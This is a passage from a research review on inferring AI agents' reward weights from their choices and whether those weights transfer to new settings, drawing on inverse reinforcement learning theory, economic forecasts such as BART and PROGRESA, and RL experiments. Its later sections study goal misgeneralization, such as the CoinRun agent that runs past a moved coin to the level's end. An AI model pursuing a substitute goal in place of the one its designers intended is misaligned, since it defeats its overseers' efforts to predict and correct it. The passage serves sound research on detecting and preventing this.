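Observing the agent in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity, because a misleading reward then has to fit its behavior in both. In the first example, a few trips where safety costs 10 minutes per point would separate a rate of 4 from a rate of 40. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the exact condition for agents that choose with a known amount of noise. For each environment i, let Mᵢ be the stack of matrices I − γᵢTₐ, one for each action a, where Tₐ holds the transition probabilities for that action and I is the identity matrix. If there are n states, behavior in environments 1 and 2 determines the reward up to a constant exactly when

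rank [M₁ M₂] = 2n − 1

The rank (the number of independent columns) is lower than this when some shaping other than adding a constant leaves behavior unchanged in both environments.

Predicting behavior in one particular new environment requires less. Two observed environments suffice for a third exactly when

rank [M₁ M₂] = rank [M₁ M₂ 0 ; M₁ 0 M₃] − n

where the semicolon separates two rows of blocks. In words, observing the agent in the third environment would reveal nothing more about its reward. If the condition fails, some reward fits both observed environments perfectly and still leads to worse behavior in the third.

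The weaker condition is useful because full identification is often impossible. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can determine an unrestricted reward if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. In a simulated grid where wind pushed the agent, they never recovered the full reward. But the reward they recovered from four environments with different winds was good enough for any other distribution of wind, and further environments added nothing.

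Their result for weighted features comes closest to tradeoff weights. They simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With an unrestricted reward, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to infer it. They then correctly assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, and the same two environments determined all three weights exactly, as 1, 1 and −1.

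### How much error to expect

These conditions assume perfect knowledge of how the agent behaves, which no finite set of observations can provide. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how a reward inferred without that knowledge can fail badly in a new environment. In its example, an agent moves between two states, A and B, and its true reward is for being in B. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, one action in A has a very slight effect. The rank condition holds, yet the opposite reward, for avoiding B, fits the behavior in both environments almost perfectly, because an agent with so little influence over where it goes reveals little about which state it prefers. In a third environment, where the agent can stay in B for as long as it likes,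 the two rewards imply opposite behavior.

They therefore define transfer with a margin of error. An inferred reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, the policy that is best for the inferred reward falls short of the best possible by at most ε, measured by the agent's true objective. If the observed behavior in two environments is within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward, then that reward transfers to every set of transitions with

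ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

The angle θ measures how different the two environments are, and η and σ depend on the noise and the size of the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the error bound about four times larger, so environments that differ only slightly are a poor basis for predicting choices in very different ones.

With only one observed environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can still guarantee approximate transfer to environments that are similar enough. This is consistent with the finding that tiny changes can ruin transfer, because their bound grows with the squared distance between the two most different rewards that the researcher allows. Rewards like −900 and 1,010 make the bound too large to be useful.

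The constants are also very large under the usual noise. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a noise weight of 1, just two of the factors in the two-environment bound multiply the error by about 8 × 10¹⁵. The bound gets worse as the agent becomes more consistent, for the same reason that the agent in the first example revealed so little. So the theorem is more useful for choosing which environments to observe than for estimating the size of the error. The experiments support that use. They inferred rewards from behavior in two windy grids, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. Stronger winds made the two grids more different, and the inferred rewards transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with rearranged controls.

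### Choosing what to observe

If the delivery agent's exchange rate is somewhere between 3 and 43, a researcher can narrow it down quickly by offering safety at 23 minutes per point, then halving the remaining range each time. Five choices by a perfectly consistent agent would fix the rate to within 1.25 minutes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to whole environments. The procedure works as follows:

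1. Observe the agent in each available environment in turn, until the estimated weights are reliable enough to guide the search.
2. For each environment, calculate how much the agent's behavior there would change if its weights were slightly different, and compare this with what earlier observations have already revealed.
3. Observe the agent in the environment that promises the most new information, update the weights and repeat.

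After the warm-up, the error bound for the worst available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed runs. The number of environments to choose from affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term that depends on how much behavior there relies on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More observations cannot reduce this term. In the first example, observing more trips at 3 minutes per point or less would not help predict a choice at 10 minutes per point.

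Villin and colleagues tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave it 100 observed runs from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 unseen ones. In one kind of set, rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of environments, while the other kind mixed similar and dissimilar environments.

| Method | Worst loss, all pairs different | Worst loss, mixed set |
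|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavior copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing which environment to observe helped most in the mixed set, where taking the environments in turn wastes observations on near-duplicates. The last two rows matter more for anyone who infers weights from a single test. With only one environment observed, a model that copied the agent's behavior predicted better policies for unseen environments than the inferred reward did. The supposed advantage of weights over imitation appeared only once the observations covered several different environments.

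In a second experiment, the agent had to reach goals in 100 mazes. Active choice often picked unsolvable mazes, and it needed 20 runs to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. In an open maze with every goal walled off, the agent wandered evenly, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally. A similar test for tradeoff weights would include choices in which the agent cannot get what it seems to want, to see whether it cares about anything else.

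### A wrong model of how the agent chooses

Inferring weights from choices always requires a model of how the weights produce choices. Suppose the delivery agent has weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per point of risk, so its exchange rate is 5 minutes per point. It also gives a bonus of 0.2 to whichever route is listed first. The agent will then accept up to 3 extra minutes to remove one point of risk when the fast route is listed first, and up to 7 when the slow route is. A researcher who overlooks the bonus and sees only one order will infer the wrong rate, and the error will show up only when the order changes.

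Some mistakes of this kind are harmless. Skalse and Abate compared the standard models of choice and found that when the logit rule is applied to the long-run value of each action, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly in the original environment even if the researcher is wrong about how noisy the agent is. If the researcher needs only the best policy, the rule works for any agent that tries every action sometimes and takes the best ones most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates wrong assumptions about the discount factor or the environment's transitions.

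An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor infers the wrong exchange rate between time and risk from choices about delayed risks. Suppose an agent would give up 10 minutes to remove a point of immediate risk, and discounts by 0.9 per step. It would then give up only about 3.5 minutes to remove a point of risk ten steps away. An observer who sees this and assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers that the agent would give up 5.8 minutes per point of immediate risk. The observer still predicts every choice with a ten-step delay correctly, because the two errors cancel. But when the risk is immediate and removing a point of it takes 8 minutes, the observer predicts that the agent will take the faster route, and it takes the safer one.

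*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error in the assumed discount factor or transitions can't be guaranteed to do little damage to the inferred reward. The paper uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when one reverses the other's ranking. However small the error in either quantity, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards will be below 0.5, at which they are nearly unrelated. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected small errors of this kind to do little damage.

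Small errors in the observed behavior can be just as serious. An agent that takes the safer route 51% of the time behaves almost identically to one that takes it 49% of the time, but the first slightly prefers safety and the second slightly prefers speed. A sampling error of two percentage points is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

These are worst cases over very broad classes of rewards. They rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that typical errors are large. In the discounting example, which used ordinary numbers, the rate was wrong by less than a factor of two. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to agents that choose imperfectly, as do Villin and colleagues. Both add an error that depends on how far the agent falls short of optimal. It would therefore be more informative to report how much the inferred weights change under several plausible models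 of choice than to report one set of weights.

### What the guarantees assume

The positive results above all describe an idealized agent, and a trained neural network may differ from it in several ways.

| Assumption | How a trained network may violate it |
|---|---|
| The agent has one fixed reward in every environment | Its priorities depend on the prompt, the role or the surroundings |
| It pursues that reward well in every environment | It repeats habits that worked in training |
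| Its noise has a known form, and often a known level | It is consistent in some contexts and erratic in others |
| The researcher knows what its actions lead to, and so does the agent | It misjudges the consequences in unfamiliar settings |
| The reward has a known form, often a weighted sum of listed features | It responds to something that nobody measured |
| There is a manageable list of states, and the agent can reach the relevant ones | Its inputs are texts or images too varied to list |

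The first assumption is the most important, because observations from several environments should be combined only if they all reflect the same reward. If the delivery agent has an exchange rate of 4 in cities and 40 near hospitals, a single rate fitted to all its trips can be wrong in both places, just as weights fitted to two wordings can be wrong under each. Adding environments would then make the estimate look better supported without making it correct. This is a concern with language models, which can take on many roles.

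The second assumption is that the agent works out the best policy for its reward in the new environment. Experimenters create this situation when they retrain an agent on a recovered reward. But a trained network is not normally retrained each time its surroundings change, so it may keep behaving in ways that no longer serve the inferred reward, like the game-playing agent that kept running to the end of the level after its coin had moved. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent as its environment changes over time, but they assume that the agent adapts to each change. If it doesn't, its reward will seem to have changed.

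Researchers can partly test the first assumption. If a consistent agent's choices in one city imply an exchange rate above 8 and its choices in another imply a rate below 5, no single rate fits both. The same test works for a full reward function. With three or more actions, the equations that link behavior in two environments usually outnumber the unknowns, so they may have no common solution. If the test fails, the reward changed or the model of choice is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence, because an agent whose choices in both cities imply a rate between 5 and 8 may still use a different rate in a third.

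## How weights fitted to human choices have forecast new choices

People don't satisfy these assumptions either. They follow habits, misjudge consequences and care about things that no survey measures. Since the 1970s, economists have nevertheless used weights fitted to human choices to forecast new choices, and in a few cases they have checked the forecasts against what people later did.

### The BART forecast

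In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building a rail system called Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART. McFadden wanted to see whether a random utility model could predict demand for a way of traveling that commuters had never used. As McFadden recounts in Access Magazine, his team surveyed travelers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the second group again in 1975, when BART was running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's forecast was 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

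The full test was much less successful than these figures suggest. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, Kenneth Train (1977) fitted a logit model to the commuting choices of 771 workers before BART was available. They drove alone, carpooled, or took a bus that they reached on foot or by car. The model had weights for cost, walking time, waiting time and time in the vehicle, among other things. One minute of walking counted as much as 2.7 minutes on the bus.

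To forecast BART's share, Train calculated the time and cost of BART trips for workers in a later sample and applied the old weights. Train also had to guess the model's constants for BART, as with any new mode, and assumed that BART had the same constant as a bus reached the same way, whether on foot or by car.

| Way of getting to work | Actual | Predicted | Actual, without walking to BART | Predicted, without walking to BART |
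|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 59.5% | 53.2% | 59.9% | 55.8% |
| Shared car | 21.6% | 21.0% | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 10.7% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Bus, reached by car | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 0.6% | 7.5% | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| BART, reached by car | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| All BART | 6.8% | 12.3% | 6.2% | 6.3% |

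With every option included, the model predicted nearly twice as many BART riders as there were, only a little better than the official forecast. The main error was in predicting how many people would walk to a station, which only four people in the sample did. Train then removed this option and those four people, after which the predicted BART share was 6.3% and the actual share was 6.2%, the same figures McFadden gives. Nobody could have known to make this exclusion before seeing the results. The near-perfect match is also partly luck, since BART's share has a standard error of about one percentage point in a sample of about 635 people.

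The logit rule's treatment of similar options explains only part of the error. The original model overpredicted total public transport use by 37%, and two alternatives that treated bus and BART as related options still overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. The assumed constant for walking to BART was a bigger problem. When Train refitted the model to the later data, that constant was clearly lower than assumed, while the weights on time showed no significant difference between bus and BART. The weights may therefore have carried over to the new mode even though the forecast failed, but with so few BART riders, the test could have missed a real difference. McFadden blames the weights more directly, writing that the team overestimated people's willingness to walk and was partly "right for the wrong reasons".

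Some inputs were also wrong. Train took the walking times to bus stops from a plan of the 1980 network, which included lines that didn't exist yet. This made the walks look too short and probably explains why the model still predicted too many bus riders after the exclusion.

### Holding out a whole policy

A stronger test fits the model without any data on the change it has to predict. In 1997, Mexico began a program called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the program and 186 to a control group. The average payment, including some other aid, was about a quarter of a family's income. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) fitted a model of parents' decisions using data only from the control group and from the treatment group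 before the program began, so no family in the data had received the subsidy. They then predicted the subsidy's effect and compared the prediction with the experiment's results.

No family in the fitting data had been paid to send a child to school, so the researchers used the way school attendance varied with family income and children's wages to infer how parents would respond to a subsidy. Suppose a family earns 200 a month, its child could earn another 50, and the subsidy for attending school is 20. The family will have 220 if the child attends school and 250 if the child works. A family without a subsidy that earns 220, and whose child could earn 30, has the same two options, so its choice is evidence of what the subsidized family would do.

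This argument assumes that parents treat subsidy money and a child's earnings alike. To relax that assumption, Todd and Wolpin would have needed data from subsidized families, which Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago used in a rival model. Todd and Wolpin's model was far more elaborate than a weighted sum, since it covered decisions about having children, schooling and work over much of a couple's life and allowed for unobserved types of household. Its predictions still tracked the experimental results closely.

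Todd and Wolpin preferred this test to a measure of fit because researchers commonly revise a model until it fits the data they have. They also checked whether control families changed their behavior because they expected to join the program later. If the families had, the model should have fitted 1998 worse than 1997, but it fitted both years about equally well. The successful test gave Todd and Wolpin some grounds for simulating policies that Mexico had not tried, such as doubling the subsidy or paying a bonus only on graduation. The prediction for the graduation bonus is riskier because it also depends on how parents value a payment that is years away.

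The experiment's data already existed when Todd and Wolpin published their model, so readers have to trust that the results did not influence its design. Pathak and Shi (2014) removed this doubt in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* by publishing their forecast before the outcome was known. They used choice models and a simpler alternative to predict demand for Boston's public schools after an upcoming change to which schools each family could apply to.

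The choice models did not consistently beat the simple rule. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, attributed most of this failure to wrong predictions about who would apply. When they supplied the correct applicant characteristics, the unchanged models consistently beat the rule. Refitting the models to choices made after the reform did not significantly improve their accuracy, so the original weights had transferred well.

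### Transfer across 44 groups of people

Each of these cases is a single forecast, so any success could be luck. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, instead measured transfer between many pairs of domains. They collected valuations of simple lotteries from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers, and treated each group as a domain. They fitted each model to one group and used it, unchanged, to predict the valuations of each of the others, which gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 tests per model.

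They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, one of them a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes and choices under uncertainty.

The flexible methods did slightly better when training and test data came from the same group. Both beat expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

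The economic models did better at predicting groups they had not been fitted to. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods could reach when fitted to the new group itself. This ratio typically ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods could transfer almost perfectly, but when they transferred badly, the random forest's errors were much larger.

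The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 1,892 tests. They are also forecasts for a new group. If there are n groups, a model is fitted to r of them, and the upper limit is the τ-th quantile of the observed errors, the chance that the next error falls inside the range is at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

With n = 44, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, this comes to about 81%. The guarantee holds only if the new group is drawn at random from the same source as the others.

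Andrews and colleagues doubt that the machine-learning methods transferred worse only because flexible methods learn quirks of one group. One reason is that prospect theory is also quite flexible, as its low restrictiveness shows. They also reran the analysis on 30 groups from different countries who had valued almost exactly the same lotteries, and there the transfer errors of the economic models and the machine-learning methods were indistinguishable. The random forest predicted as well as prospect theory for new people but less well for new lotteries.

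To see why, suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on this one observation predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility uses the observation to estimate how strongly people dislike risk. For a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, expected utility predicts a little under $11, while the tree still predicts $3. Accordingly, the gap between the methods was largest when the training lotteries all had the same prizes. A simple rule for predicting the gap put the random forest's error at about 5.5 times prospect theory's in those cases and 1.4 times otherwise. The gap narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained each method on three groups instead of one.

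Tuning the machine-learning methods to predict held-out choices within the training group made them transfer worse than leaving their settings at the defaults. Success on this easier test was therefore weak evidence of transfer.

### Stated and real willingness to pay

The commuters and the Mexican parents made choices with real consequences. Many surveys instead ask people what they would pay for something, without charging them. People usually overstate their willingness to pay, which is their exchange rate between money and a good. The difference between the stated and real amounts is called hypothetical bias.

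Estimates of how much people overstate their willingness to pay vary widely. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covers 159 comparisons from 50 papers, in which stated amounts were on average 3.2 times real payments. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports overstatement by a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies. In another set of 83 comparisons, the median ratio was 1.35, but a few ratios were very large. An average can therefore be a poor guide to the error for any particular good.

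Better questions can shrink the gap between stated and real payments. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, a meta-analysis by Penn and Hu found that stressing the importance of honest answers reduced it by 95%. The other remedy is calibration, which corrects stated amounts using data on real ones. Suppose commuters say they would pay $6 to save half an hour and $4 for a guaranteed seat, but really pay $3 and $2. Dividing by two corrects both answers. The survey measured the tradeoff between time and comfort correctly, because only the weight on money was wrong.

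If the commuters really pay $3 and $1, no single factor can correct the survey's figures. The survey's weights are wrong about how commuters trade time against comfort, and a researcher who corrects each good separately is measuring real choices again. A researcher can check whether a single factor works by estimating it from some goods and testing it on others. This is still a held-out test, though a weaker one than leaving every weight unchanged.

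### What AI researchers can copy

The Mexican design is easy to adapt. Suppose researchers have fitted the delivery agent's weights, −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per point of risk, on trips with no reward for caution. They then offer to extend its deadline by five minutes whenever it takes the slow route. If the agent values those extra minutes as much as minutes of travel saved, the offer should have the same effect as shortening the slow route by five minutes. For the pair of routes that it had chosen equally often, the share of slow trips should rise from 50% to 62%. The researchers can test this by making the offer on a random half of trips and comparing the two halves. They can use identical copies of the agent in both halves, which is impossible with villages.

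Publishing the forecast first is just as practical. The BART case shows that the published plan should include any exclusions. The Boston case shows why it helps to record the inputs separately from the weights. If a forecast fails, researchers can then correct the inputs and check whether the same weights would have worked. The lottery study suggests fitting weights in each of many tasks and testing them in all the others. Some of the tasks should cover ranges of time and risk that the rest do not.

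The guarantee from the lottery study is harder to apply to an AI, because the situations an AI meets in use are rarely a random sample of those its developers tested. If some kinds of situation were up to five times as common, or as rare, in use as in testing, the guaranteed chance that the error stays below its upper limit would fall from 91% to 59% with 44 test domains, even if researchers weighted the domains correctly to allow for the difference.

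Forecasts about people also benefit from averaging, because mistakes about different people partly cancel. Train's model correctly identified how 68% of the commuters it was fitted to traveled, while guessing that everyone drove alone would have been right for 56%. Such a model can still predict total ridership well. Copies of one language model are likely to share the same quirks, so a change of wording that makes a forecast wrong for one copy may make it wrong for all of them.

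Economists can correct for hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. A language model usually has no money of its own, so researchers first have to decide which of its behaviors should count as the real choice.

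## Reinforcement learning agents in changed environments

That decision is easier for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Such an agent's actions in its maze or video game are its real choices. Experimenters can also change the maze, or even the agent's body, and watch what it does.

Suppose a researcher has inferred the delivery agent's weights from its trips in one city. They could use those weights as a reward to train a new agent in a second city and see how well it performs. Or they could move the original agent to the second city and see whether it behaves as the weights predict. Most transfer experiments train a new agent, but only moving the original one tests whether the weights predict its choices, because the original brings habits from the first city that a new agent wouldn't have.

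### New agents trained on recovered rewards

Fu and colleagues, who analyzed how shaped rewards mislead in new environments, also built a method to avoid them, called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). One network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's behavior from a learner's, while the learner trains to fool it. The discriminator scores each step from state s to state s′ using

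f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h absorbs potential shaping, so g should contain only the reward for being in each state. The researchers then train a new agent on g in the changed environment.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2017) tested whether rewards inferred from an expert's behavior by this method, AIRL, could train agents in changed environments. In the first test, a maze wall forced the agent around the left side during training and around the right side afterward. A policy copied from the expert kept to the old path, which was now blocked, and so did agents trained on rewards that could depend on actions. Only agents trained on AIRL rewards that depended on state alone consistently reached the goal. In the second test, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled and shrunk. A new agent trained on the inferred reward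 learned to crawl with the other two legs and scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward and −58.8 for the copied policy.

Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests in *OPIRL*, and AIRL did much worse. Their method, OPIRL, reuses stored experience, so it needs fewer interactions with the environment. They also tested f-IRL, which matches how often the expert visits each state, and an imitation method that copies behavior without inferring a reward. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

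| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with doubled legs | Ant with two short legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied behavior | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| AIRL | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| f-IRL | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| OPIRL | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| True reward | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

OPIRL scored close to the true reward in the maze and on the short-legged ant. On the ant with doubled legs, it reached only 37% of the true reward's score, and its results varied widely between runs.

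Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute AIRL's poor transfer to the training algorithms rather than its basic design. They prove that a large environment with randomly drawn transitions almost always meets the condition for recovering a state-only reward. They improved transfer by inferring the reward with a more stable algorithm, which learns only from the agent's current behavior, and training the new agent with one that reuses past experience.

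Another obstacle is that the expert may never have visited the places that matter in the new environment. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool data from many agents with different rewards, so that one agent's visits can cover places another missed. This works if the rewards are all mixtures of a few shared components. Their method lost less reward in new environments than competing methods did. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for taking the new environment into account while inferring the reward in the old one.

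Researchers must also choose among the many rewards that fit the same behavior. Some methods pick one arbitrarily, while others minimize the average loss over all the candidates, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains. Averaging requires assuming how likely each candidate is. Either approach may produce a useful new agent without identifying the reward that the original agent follows.

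### Forecasts about the original agent

Fu and colleagues compared ants trained on the recovered reward with a copy of the expert, but not with the expert itself. The copy had run almost perfectly on four legs but could not move forward at all after the injury. If the expert would have failed in the same way, the copy was a better predictor of the expert's behavior than the recovered reward, even though ants trained on that reward ran better.

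A few experiments test predictions about the same agent in a new setting. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a method called ROTE represents an agent's behavior as a short program. ROTE observed a scripted agent, such as one patrolling counterclockwise, for 20 steps and then predicted its next 10 actions in a different environment. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original environment but still more accurate than those of all the alternatives. The test favored ROTE because programs controlled the agents. Even so, the result suggests that if an agent follows a rule, an inferred rule can predict its behavior in a new environment better than an inferred goal.

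An observer who knows an agent's goal can still mispredict its actions, because the agent may misunderstand its new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore identifies the set of actions an agent might take under any of the beliefs it could plausibly hold about how its environment works. This set can be too large to support any one prediction.

### The coin-collecting agent

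The best-known test of an original agent in a changed environment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin.

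After the agent learned to finish these levels reliably, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach.

No analysis of the agent's behavior in the training levels could have predicted this. Suppose the agent gives one weight to the coin and another to the end of the level. In training it always gets both or neither, so its choices depend only on the sum, and weights of 8 and 2 imply the same behavior as weights of 2 and 8. If the coin is moved to the middle and touching it ends the level, the agent can get only one of the two. It takes the coin if the weights are 8 and 2, but runs past it if they are 2 and 8. A held-out test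 on new levels with the coin still at the end would have confirmed both sets of weights, much as trips that never required more than 3 minutes per point confirmed very different exchange rates.

Training leaves the same ambiguity for the agent. The reward was correct, but an agent could earn it in full either by collecting coins or by running to the end. The goal it learns then depends on what its network and training algorithm pick up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal or are simpler, as moving right is simpler than recognizing a coin.

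They found similar results in other games:

- **Cheese in a maze.** A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese moved.
- **Lines and gems.** An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys and chests.** An agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

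The coin experiment did not show whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the end wall, because the two had also coincided. The researchers then made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it, so moving right better described what it was pursuing.

During training, one component of the agent, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. An observer who used the critic to predict the actor would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

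### How far the coin has to move

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more randomization increased this further. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained without any random coins missed it somewhat less often than that, but this may not reflect any interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent beat a similar baseline by 3.63%, and suggests that it may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

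Slight variation in the coin's position during training can be enough for an agent to learn to find it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level then found coins anywhere. The mouse in the maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

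*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that penalize a substitute goal may not stop an agent from learning it. The paper calls a level distinguishing if pursuing the substitute goal there can reduce the agent's reward. If 2% of levels are distinguishing and rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.02 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score may therefore produce this agent. The proof shows only that this can happen. In the paper's experiments, agents given ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in two games, and about 1% in a third.

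They also tested a way to find such levels automatically:

1. Estimate the agent's regret on each level, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and what the agent gets.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret and train on them more often.
3. In the more advanced version, make small random edits to these levels to produce similar ones.

If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, it has high regret on levels with such cheese, so the method soon makes those levels more common in training. In this game, every version of the method produced agents that generalized correctly when only 1% of the original levels had cheese outside the corner. In theory, an agent trained perfectly this way has low regret under any mix of the available levels.

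The search can amplify only the levels it finds, so if none of the original levels are distinguishing, it fails unless the edits can create some. It also needs a good estimate of the best achievable reward. In the keys game, one version used the agent's highest score on a level as its estimate and did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels.

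### Forecasting goals from training history

When two goals earn the same reward, an observer can still forecast which one an agent will learn by studying what similar agents learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, such as a red cross, and others learned two in sequence. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had seen as goals, with 100 mazes per pair.

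The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted one score per object using three quarters of an agent's object pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Predicting unseen pairs is an easy test, but training had not required the agents to choose consistently among unfamiliar objects.

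Their second model predicts these preferences without observing the agent's choices. It gives each color and shape a weight, starts all the weights at the same value, and simulates how they would change as the agent learned each goal in turn. The simulation includes a measure of similarity between features, fitted to other agents. For a single goal, with weights that start at zero and training that runs to completion, the value of another object is

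value = (1/τ) × similarity(object, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

where τ is larger if agents pursue their goals less effectively. Their fitted numbers give a red cross a total value of 1.43 after training on it, with 0.97 for the shape and 0.47 for the color. A red diamond has the same total, but 0.63 comes from the shape and 0.80 from the color. Training behavior can't reveal either split, since the color and the shape always appear together. The actual agents differed in the same direction: the one trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, and the one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds.

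The model's average error was 0.153 on training histories left out of the fitting. Uniform guessing gave an error of 0.368, and directly fitting each agent's actual choices, with a separate score for every object, gave 0.092. The model closed 78% of the gap between the two. A version that used only the agent's most recent goal had an error of 0.207, and the full model closed 47% of the gap between that version and the direct fit. The full model also predicted the preferences of agents with two goals, with an error of 0.185, after being fitted only to agents with one.

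Agents often kept older goals after later training. An agent trained to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still valued blue objects and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent relied on that feature and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more strongly but never valued crosses much.

All the agents used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, so the similarity values probably apply only to them. Using the method elsewhere would first require training many comparable agents and observing their choices, which is feasible for small maze agents but would be very expensive for large models.

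### Lost competence and changed weights

An agent that behaves differently in a new environment may have the same priorities as before but be unable to act on them. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) provides a clear case. Many of its agents receive the tradeoff weights as an input, so the researchers know which weights those agents are supposed to follow and don't have to infer them.

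Researchers trained agents across many versions of three games and three simulated robots, and compared the range of tradeoffs each agent could achieve with the best known range for each test environment. A score of 1 means the agent matched the best known range. The best method for each game or robot typically scored 0.66 in a moon-landing game, 0.56 on a hopping robot, 0.41 on a humanoid, 0.37 in a maze with lava, 0.28 on a running robot and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros.

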